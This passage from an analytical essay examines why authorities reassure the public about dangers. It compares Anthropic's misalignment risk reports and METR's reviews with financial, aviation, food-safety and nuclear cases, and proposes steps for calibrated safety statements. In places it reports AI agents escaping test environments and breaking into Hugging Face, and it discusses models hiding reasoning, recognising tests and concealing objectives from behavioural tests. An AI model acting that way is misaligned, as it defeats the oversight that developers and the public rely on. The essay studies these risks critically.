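Anthropic also listed four ways it might be wrong about misalignment, and evidence for any of them could change its mind again. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or might change suddenly as they get larger. They might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

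This list is more than Bernanke gave Congress or Boeing gave its passengers. But Anthropic did not attach an amount to any of the four items, so nobody can say in advance how much covert capability, for example, would raise the risk above "low". METR had asked for more detail in its 2025 review, suggesting that Anthropic identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR suggested making that claim firmer by defining complexity by the length of the task.

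Soon afterwards, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as what it found when it studied incidents involving its own models. Those audits are one of the four supports for the grade of "very unlikely". The incidents may not have been severe as the August report defines the word, since its definition requires a link to catastrophe. But without a stated rule for changing the grade, readers can't tell whether the admission should have changed it.

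### Thresholds that moved between reports

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will treat a model as more dangerous. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds before the August report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried by the weapons threshold, which now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. Substitution is a reasonable main concern, but a model might help someone make a new weapon in some other way. He accepts that developers may sometimes relax a rule, but he wants a much stronger case for changing one, especially when a model is about to reach the existing limit. NASA's engine managers had similarly relaxed a rule when they began counting only blades that broke right through as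 failures.

In Anthropic's defense, it told readers that it had changed the thresholds and gave each change its own section near the front of the report. More specific wording can also make a threshold easier to test, and the research threshold was soon tested.

### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports with very different amounts of access.

| Date of review | Subject | What METR could use |
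|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers and interviews |
| March 2026 | Report on Opus 4.6 | An unredacted report and other non-public evidence |
| May 2026 | February report, automated research | Extra non-public material |
| 20 October 2026 | August report, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| 5 November 2026 | August report, automated research | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |

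In October 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its main disagreement was about "instinctual" reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought the model might reason about misaligned goals without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it created much risk.

The review also led Anthropic to change the report. An earlier draft of METR's comments listed 23 problems, 6 of them significant. The published version lists 12, a few of them new, and 3 are significant. The number fell partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier problems. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. METR drew partly on its own measurements of the model, so it did not depend entirely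 on what Anthropic chose to supply.

The May review was the harshest. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and it was poor evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and had considered only full automation, although a model that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it could be dangerous too.

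METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone. So Anthropic's statement appears to have been true but poorly supported at the time. Without an outside review, a reader would have had no reason to distinguish whether the statement was true from whether it was well supported.

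Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review for METR as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer with only that report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic described the evidence accurately or left something out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during its publication checks.

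### The early-warning threshold

The review of 5 November followed a much deeper investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. One test in Anthropic's rules is whether the pace of progress has doubled compared with the pace before AI assistance. Anthropic had concluded in August that it had not yet doubled.

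METR also used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

A rough calculation shows why people could disagree about a doubling. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so a doubling is well within the range. Researchers were already using some AI in the comparison period, so the increase over an unassisted pace could be larger. But these figures are for October, and July's may have been lower.

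The estimate also depends heavily on method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Cotra took a firmer position than her colleagues. She concluded from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's rules that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

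METR could challenge Anthropic on the threshold because a doubling can be measured, even if people measure it differently. The word "low" is much harder to challenge. METR and Anthropic agreed on it in November, but they may have had quite different probabilities in mind.

Accounts differ on Anthropic's February grade for automated research. METR reported it as "very low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), treats the August grade of "low" as unchanged from February, though held with less confidence because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models.

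### The redacted evidence

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would slow the acceleration, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

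Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had explained more generally in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its approach is to show that information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

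The reason given in November is fair. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods for achieving it would increase the danger. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so safety and commercial motives both favor them, and an outsider cannot separate the two. The issue had been minor in 2025, when Anthropic redacted only limited passages from the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) and METR judged the cuts reasonable. The only redacted details that mattered to METR's conclusions were those comparing the capabilities of different models. After METR asked for a summary, Anthropic publicly described what it had shown METR.

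METR also wrote that much of the redacted material it saw in November had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem than if they hid a simple measurement, which a trustworthy witness could report, because other experts might interpret the evidence differently but cannot see it. Cotra argues that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

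### The reports as reassurances

Anthropic's reports are in several ways better than the reassurances in the older cases. The FAA did not disclose its estimate of 15 crashes, and British ministers left out the Southwood report's warning about the consequences if the scientists were wrong. Anthropic publishes its reasoning, lists ways it could be mistaken, and links to reviewers who disagree with parts of that reasoning. It also raised its own rating before any catastrophe had occurred.

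Anthropic has also disclosed things against its interest. The August report revealed the existence of Model 2. It also admitted a past lapse in a safeguard against biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as the most serious thing in the document. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but came to think that Anthropic was volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information, provided it was not silently omitting the worst of it.

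That condition is hard for a reader to check. METR can partly check it, depending on its access and its independence from the company it examines. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an outside review of the report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

The misalignment rating covers less than many readers would assume. It excludes honest mistakes and careless work by a model, and Anthropic does not treat cyberattacks as one of its main categories of catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that most of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was done in pursuit of some other goal, not for its own sake. An AI system could therefore cause a serious accident without contradicting a rating of "low".

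Readers also cannot use outcomes to check the ratings. No catastrophe followed February's "very low" rating, but none would have been expected whether the risk was 0.06% or 2.4%. Nothing public shows that Anthropic understated the danger of misalignment given the evidence it had in February, so calling that rating a false reassurance would be unfair. But "very low" is vague enough that even a fortyfold understatement might go unnoticed.

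The ratings also become outdated quickly. The August report described the models as of 15 July, a month before its publication, and METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low nearly four months after 15 July. If Anthropic's models were by then improving about twice as fast as before, those months brought nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

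## Why authorities reassure: what the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, someone with authority or inside knowledge told the public that a danger was small or under control. The table compares what the speakers knew and what they stood to gain or lose, though a possible gain does not prove a motive.

| Speaker | Claim | What the speaker knew | Gain if people believed it | Cost to the speaker if wrong | Outcome |
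|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Bernanke, 2007 | Subprime trouble "likely to be contained" | Colleagues shared his forecast but saw a growing chance of something much worse | Calmer markets, less criticism of the Fed as a regulator | Credibility | Market turmoil within months, then recession |
| Bank supervisors, 2009–2011 | Most large banks could survive a bad recession | Each bank's figures, but in Europe little about the effect of a government default | No run on the banks | Credibility | Most American banks raised the capital they lacked; Irish banks and Dexia needed rescue |
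| British ministers, 1989–1996 | Beef was safe | Scientists thought human infection unlikely but "extremely serious" if it happened | No food scare, steady farm incomes | Public trust | Export ban; 178 deaths by 2025 |
| Boeing and the FAA, 2018–2019 | The 737 MAX was safe to fly | Boeing's safety board had found a problem; the FAA expected 15 more crashes without a fix | Boeing: share price and sales. FAA: no need to ground an aircraft it had approved | Boeing: billions of dollars. FAA: reputation | A second crash, with 157 deaths |
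| Bernardo De Bernardinis, L'Aquila, 2009 | "No danger" | Scientists thought a large earthquake unlikely but possible | Calmer residents | A two-year sentence | 309 deaths |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Environments "continuously monitored" | Agents had reached the internet by late May; some tests lacked chain-of-thought monitors | Trust from regulators and customers | A lawsuit, still undecided | Break-in at Hugging Face |
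| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Risk from misaligned models "very low", later "low" | Detailed evidence, some of it redacted | Freedom to keep developing models | Little so far, since the rating is hard to disprove | No catastrophe, which proves little |

These cases are too few, and too well known, to show which motive is most common. But they do show where each explanation fails.

### Fear of panic

The BSE inquiry blamed ministers' reassurances on their fear of a public scare, and Bertolaso called the L'Aquila meeting partly to calm people down. Sociologists who study disasters think such fears of public panic are usually mistaken. They define panic as fear that makes people act foolishly, so running away from a fire does not count.

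Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, as saying he would be hard pressed to find more than a few marginal instances of panic in nearly 700 field studies. In 1977, for example, a fire at a Kentucky supper club killed 165 people. When staff told the roughly 1,200 people in the main room to leave, most queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but Clarke concludes that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt some urgency sooner.

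Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to say how rare panic is. Much of the evidence also comes from survivors, who may not want to admit that they behaved badly. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argued that officials can fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew partly on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and called their argument "evocative, not definitive".

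Officials who fear panic may withhold warnings that could save lives. On 26 December 2004, Thailand's meteorological department learned of a powerful earthquake near Sumatra about an hour before the first tsunami waves arrived. Its staff discussed whether the sea might become dangerous but issued no warning. *Tsunami Risk Communication* (Lanard and Sandman, 2005) quotes one of the department's seismologists, who said that if it warned of a possible tsunami, "people will panic very much". Three days later the Indian government warned of another tsunami, which never came, and thousands of people went to higher ground. News reports called this panic, although reporters had praised tourists for doing the same thing on the 26th after a ten-year-old girl raised the alarm.

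This research is consistent with central banks' worry about bank runs. A depositor who joins a run may be acting sensibly, but each withdrawal makes the bank less safe for everyone else. By contrast, a family that slept in its car in L'Aquila did not make the neighbours' house more likely to fall down, and a shopper who gave up beef did not make it more infectious. If the banks are sound, a central banker can therefore defend some reassurance that a food minister or an aviation regulator cannot.

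### Blame and the cost of false alarms

According to Lanard and Sandman, the Thai forecasters also worried that if no wave came, people might accuse them of spreading panic and hurting tourism. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters notice losses more than gains.

A small calculation shows how badly this can distort warnings. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, $B_f$ the blame for a false alarm and $B_m$ the blame for failing to warn. An official who cares only about blame will give a warning when

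$$p > \frac{B_f}{B_f + B_m}$$

If an official would be blamed equally for a missed disaster and a false alarm, the official stays quiet unless a disaster is more likely than not. In the L'Aquila example, someone in a fragile building should have gone outside once the chance of a disaster reached 1 in 5,000. For the official to warn people at that level, the blame for a missed disaster would have to be 4,999 times the blame for a false alarm.

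The wish to avoid blame explains why officials stay silent better than it explains why they reassure. The FAA did not disclose its estimate of 15 crashes, as a cautious bureaucrat might. But De Bernardinis could have said nothing, and he made himself easier to blame by announcing that there was "no danger".

False alarms can do harm, as one did in the United States in 1976. Early that year a swine flu virus infected about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes the disease as mild apart from one or two deaths, but officials thought the virus was descended from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed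 Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, lost his job in 1977. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) reviewed the program for pitfalls that planners might face in another pandemic.

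The decision to vaccinate right away was easier to defend than the result suggests. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a repeat meant about 675 expected deaths. But the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else, as some scientists proposed. That would have given up some protection but avoided most of the harm from vaccination if the virus never spread.

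Lanard and Sandman think that false alarms usually do little harm, and point out that tourists still visit Hawaii and Florida after unnecessary tsunami and hurricane warnings. They admit that people may pay less attention to later warnings, but they do not measure how much. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Officials therefore have some reason to limit warnings, but that does not justify telling people they are safe.

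### Money and sincere overconfidence

Commercial interest as an explanation fits Boeing best, since the company left the software update out of its press release while its share price was falling. But in four of the seven cases, all the speakers were public officials with nothing to sell, and they gave much the same kind of reassurance. Some had an industry to protect, as the British agriculture ministry did, but Bernanke and De Bernardinis are harder to explain this way.

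Overconfidence explains Bernanke's reassurances well, because he told his colleagues roughly what he told Congress. It also fits the British officials, who seem to have treated a small risk as zero. It does not fit Muilenburg, who knew that his own safety board had found a problem. Self-interest can influence even sincere beliefs, because people tend to check welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones.

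### How earlier assurances trapped Japan's nuclear industry

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's east coast. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a tsunami of no more than 5.7 metres.

In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) uses court records to show that TEPCO had reason to plan for a larger tsunami. In spring 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, above the site's height of 10 metres. TEPCO's tsunami specialists began to study sea walls. That July a senior manager, Sakae Muto, decided to keep the old tsunami estimate and ask Japan's civil engineering society to look into the matter. The specialists' manager saw this as "buying time". Another manager later admitted to prosecutors that there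 had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists.

Japanese investigators blamed the "safety myth", a belief in absolute safety that made the risk of a nuclear disaster almost unmentionable. The parliamentary inquiry, quoted in Suzuki's *Creating the "shape of this country"* (2026), explained that the myth lasted because power companies and regulators had insisted for years that safety was guaranteed, and so wanted to avoid any new rule or finding that could lead to shutdowns or lawsuits.

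TEPCO later described the same dilemma among its own staff. In its *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), the company admitted that staff had expected it would be hard to call the plant "completely safe" if they also recognised a need for measures against severe accidents. A TEPCO presentation (2012) two months earlier listed fears of lawsuits, anxiety among neighbours and a forced shutdown. In its 2013 account of the tsunami defences, TEPCO reported that design staff had assumed that merely acknowledging the need for better defences would imply that the existing plant was unsafe.

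Claiming that there is no risk at all makes later safety improvements hard to explain. A company that has promised complete safety has to say why it needs a new sea wall. If it had instead put the yearly chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10,000, it could build the wall and announce that the chance is now 1 in 50,000.

TEPCO's account, that its managers feared alarming nearby residents, may be too kind to them. The sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen, and reluctance to spend the money would look worse. But the account fits what TEPCO did just before the disaster. On 3 March 2011, according to Okuyama, its staff asked government officials to soften a draft assessment of past tsunamis in case people misused it. By 8 March the officials had added a caveat that the data were insufficient. In the managers' defence, experts disagreed about the forecast behind the 15.7-metre figure, and a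 court found the managers not criminally liable because it was not persuaded that anyone could have predicted so large a tsunami.

Boeing faced a similar problem with its press release, since announcing a software update would have led people to ask what was wrong with the software. European supervisors could hardly test banks against a Greek default while their governments were promising there would be none. Anthropic did raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low", which was easier because it had never claimed that the risk was zero.

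Suzuki fears that Japan has created a new safety myth since the accident. The new regulator sets rules that people call the strictest in the world, and power companies work through them like homework. Everyone may then assume a plant that meets the rules is safe, even from dangers the regulator did not think of. Investors could have made the same mistake about Dexia, which passed its stress test and then ran out of cash.

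### Why "safe" can carry no information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model. A speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message. The listener, who knows what the speaker wants, then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose there are 1,000 systems, which could be banks, aircraft or AI models, and 700 of them are sound. The public cannot tell which, and will use a system only if it is at least 80% confident that the system is sound. If an authority gains whenever people use a system, sound or not, it will call all 1,000 "safe". The public's confidence in each system then stays at 70%, so people use none of them. The authority loses too, because even the 700 sound systems go unused.

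Sobel and Crawford found that speakers can convey more when their interests are closer to the listener's, though still only in coarse terms. Suppose a system's safety is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 1. The listener wants to rely on the system to exactly that degree, while the speaker wants the listener to rely on it 0.1 more. The listener cannot trust exact figures, because the speaker would inflate them.

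The speaker can still inform the listener with two words, "poor" for systems below 0.3 and "good" for those above it. The listener then sets reliance at the average for the range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a system at exactly 0.3, the speaker would like a reliance of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so the speaker gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the speaker wanted only 0.02 more reliance than the system warrants, as many as five words could be informative. If the speaker wanted at least 0.25 more, the listener could learn nothing from any choice of words.

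This may be one reason why Anthropic's grades are so coarse, although genuine uncertainty would produce coarse grades too.

Real listeners are often more trusting than those in the cheap-talk model, and such talk is most dangerous when people act on it. De Bernardinis had an obvious reason to calm people whatever the scientists thought, yet some families in L'Aquila believed him and stayed indoors.

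### How a reporting rule makes a speaker believable

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a speaker who chooses a test in advance and has to report the result honestly. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can win convictions in 60% of cases by choosing how to design the investigation, even though the judge knows the design.

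The same method works for the 1,000 systems. The speaker designs a test that every sound system passes, along with a fraction *x* of the unsound ones. The share of passing systems that are sound is then

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3x}$$

This is at least 80% as long as *x* is at most about 58%, so the speaker can call up to 175 of the 300 unsound systems "safe" and the public will still believe it.

| What the speaker does | Sound systems called "safe" | Unsound systems called "safe" | Chance that a "safe" system is sound | Systems the public uses |
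|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything "safe" | 700 | 300 | 70% | 0 |
| Reports the full truth | 700 | 0 | 100% | 700 |
| Uses the most lenient believable test | 700 | 175 | 80% | 875 |

The speaker gives up calling 125 systems "safe", and in return the public believes the other 875 statements. Once people trust the test, the speaker will be tempted to pass those 125 as well, but if the public expects that, it will go back to using none of the systems. The speaker may therefore want a binding rule, and the rule needs to be hard to break in secret. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of medical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling patients if they want to publish in a major journal. They also prove that a bound speaker does at least as well as a speaker in any other communication game.

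The public gains nothing from the most lenient test. If people require 80% confidence before using a system, they consider the harm of using an unsound one to be four times the benefit of using a sound one. The harm from 175 unsound systems (175 × 4 = 700) therefore cancels the benefit of the 700 sound ones, so people can be right to believe a statement and still be no better off for hearing it. A public that required 95% confidence would do better, because the test could then pass only about 12% of unsound systems.

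To judge a reassurance, a listener can first check how often the speaker calls something unsafe. The American stress test found more than half the banks short of capital, while each European test failed fewer than one in ten. A low failure rate may only mean that most banks are sound, but an authority that never fails anyone has not shown that passing its test is good evidence of soundness.

Rules may also bind a speaker only partly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that may publish either its official report or whatever the country's leader wants. Suppose a system is tested for safety, and the public thinks there is a 30% chance that the speaker will say "safe" whatever the result. People will stop believing the results if the test passes more than about 40% of unsound systems. If they put the chance of interference above 58%, even a perfect test will not persuade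 them. An evaluator whose independence is in doubt therefore needs a stricter test to be as believable as an independent one.

Evidence that listeners can check may substitute for a binding rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a speaker who runs tests in private and chooses which results to show, but cannot fake them. Under fairly general conditions, this speaker does as well as one fully bound by a rule, though listeners still do not know how many other tests the speaker ran.

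### What staff at AI companies fear

If employees are privately much more worried than their company's statements suggest, sincere overconfidence becomes a less likely explanation for those statements. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) provides some evidence of such a gap, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees of leading AI companies felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

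Anthropic's August report rated the risk from its misaligned models as "low". In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's estimate, given after a colleague resigned over similar concerns.

The gap is real but smaller than it looks. Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The companies also did not claim that all was well. Anthropic told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, while OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow its releases. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Boeing's executives made no comparable statements about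 the 737 MAX.

The staff and the companies were also talking about different risks. Anthropic's rating covered particular models as they stood on 15 July, whereas the researcher's figure, as reported, was about AI in general. Both could be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that the current models carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe and that each of the next four generations is twice as risky as the one before, so that the last carries 8%. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the five generations is

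$$1 - (0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.96 \times 0.92) \approx 15\%$$

A company could truthfully call the risk from its current models low while its staff expected a much greater danger from the whole programme. An anonymous survey could show whether staff disagree with the company's report if it asked every employee how likely the event described in the report is, for the same models and over the same period.

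## How to write a calibrated safety statement

Employees could answer such a survey only if their company had described the event, named the models and set a time period. The seven drafting steps below start by specifying those details and end by setting a date to check whether the statement was right.

A recent announcement shows what each step adds. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They may well be right, but they did not give readers a way to check.

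### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Websites, banks and phones use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and prove who they are. It is secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the American standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" algorithms that rely on different mathematics, and organisations are gradually switching to them.

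On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) summarised this as the government seeing no immediate threat but its own NSA disagreeing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrency prices plunged, and that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements of 5 December to avoid a repeat.

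| Part of the statement | US agencies, 2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Event ruled out | An "immediate and widespread threat" to some cryptography | An "immediate threat to the public" |
| Who and until when | No group or date; a separate notice for national security networks | "The public"; no date |
| Likelihood | None | None |
| Evidence | Companies' private disclosures, and consultation with them | Their own findings, which they reported to the government |
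| Unknown or withheld | Algorithms not named | Algorithms not named; methods and exact discovery dates openly withheld |
| What would change the assessment | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Anything with a deadline | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases from 1 January | Their own systems switched in the first half of 2027 |

### Step 1: Name the event

A speaker can forecast an ability (someone could break the encryption), an act (someone breaks it) or a harm (someone loses money or secrets), and these may come years apart. Speakers most often go wrong at this step by using a vague word such as "threat", which could mean any of the three.

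"Broken" has the same problem. Schneier (2026) explained in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a real system. He had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used algorithm, was broken in this sense. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed it.

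The gap soon misled a specialist reporter. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that nobody had revealed whether the discovery weakened some algorithms or cracked them completely. Yet the same article attributed to the companies a claim they had not made, that the findings were not on the cusp of breaking today's encryption.

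Speakers can also deny something so extreme that the denial doesn't help. A US official told Caputo and colleagues, "The world is not ending." The official also said that bank accounts were not being drained, which was more useful because it named a harm that people would notice.

### Step 2: Say who is covered and until when

The agencies denied only an "immediate and widespread" threat, so a few targets could still have faced an immediate one. The companies denied only a threat "to the public," which did not exclude a threat to an embassy. Neither statement covered risk in the following year. A speaker should name the groups whose risk differs and give the calendar date through which the statement applies to each.

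Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closer to a calibrated statement. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". He said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He named the likely attackers and a specific harm, but he did not say what period his statement covered either.

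The period matters especially here because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and the hospital takes three years to switch. Records it sends at the end of 2029 must then stay unreadable until the end of 2049. If someone works out a practical attack in 2040, those records are exposed, although the threat was in no ordinary sense immediate in 2026. A password that its owner changes every month is a different matter. (An attacker cannot go back and forge an old login, so the problem concerns secrecy only.)

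The two notices of 2 December are therefore compatible. Most people could be safe for now while an agency with long-lived secrets needed to hurry, but the agencies that issued the notices left readers to work this out.

### Step 3: Give a probability or a range

The most common mistake in safety statements is to give an adjective instead of a number. The best evidence about how people read such words comes from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which defines its terms numerically. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

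In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported an experiment in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the panel had in mind. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. The estimates also varied widely, partly with people's views on climate change. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought the estimates closer to the panel's definitions. Budescu and colleagues found similar results in a 2014 study covering 24 countries.

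A speaker who says that a disaster is "very unlikely" may therefore alarm some people more than intended, but others will take it to mean there is no risk, as British officials apparently did with BSE. Even a scale with published definitions is too coarse for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers both shuttle estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's grades of "low" and "very low" have no published definitions.

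Officials can give a range when they object, as they often do, that they cannot calculate a probability. Even a wide range may be enough to act on. An organisation that would switch early whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 1 in 100 could use "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500", because the whole range is below that threshold. The speaker should explain whether the range is, for example, the spread of several experts' best guesses or an interval that one expert is 90% sure contains the true figure.

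When a danger has recently changed, listeners also need to know its usual level, as the people of L'Aquila did. Before the discovery, experts expected quantum computers to threaten the same algorithms eventually, so the companies could have said how much sooner they now expect a practical attack.

### Step 4: State the evidence and who has checked it

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "claim inventory" for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim along with the materials needed to check it. They would also state which version of the system they tested, in what setting, with which parts of the system running, and what remained uncertain.

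Their invented example is a claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 test prompts. The scope statement adds that the testers switched off the model's safeguards, did not let it work as an agent, and did not estimate the AI judges' error rate. Readers can then tell that the result doesn't show what the model could do with tools and several hours. OpenAI's claim that it continuously monitored its "environments" needed a scope statement too.

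Some evidence cannot support a safety claim, however carefully the speaker describes it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind for the conclusion. The paper accepts that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or put bounds on how biased it is. But these tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

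Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the tests, and a model with one behaves well enough to pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 9.1\%$$

so a perfect result has hardly changed the estimate. Evidence from inside the model could do better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe were as good at picking out deceptive models, and caught 95% of them, a pass would reduce 10% to about 0.6%. But nobody knows whether probes would work as well on a kind of deception that researchers had not anticipated, and outside evaluators seldom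 have the access to run them.

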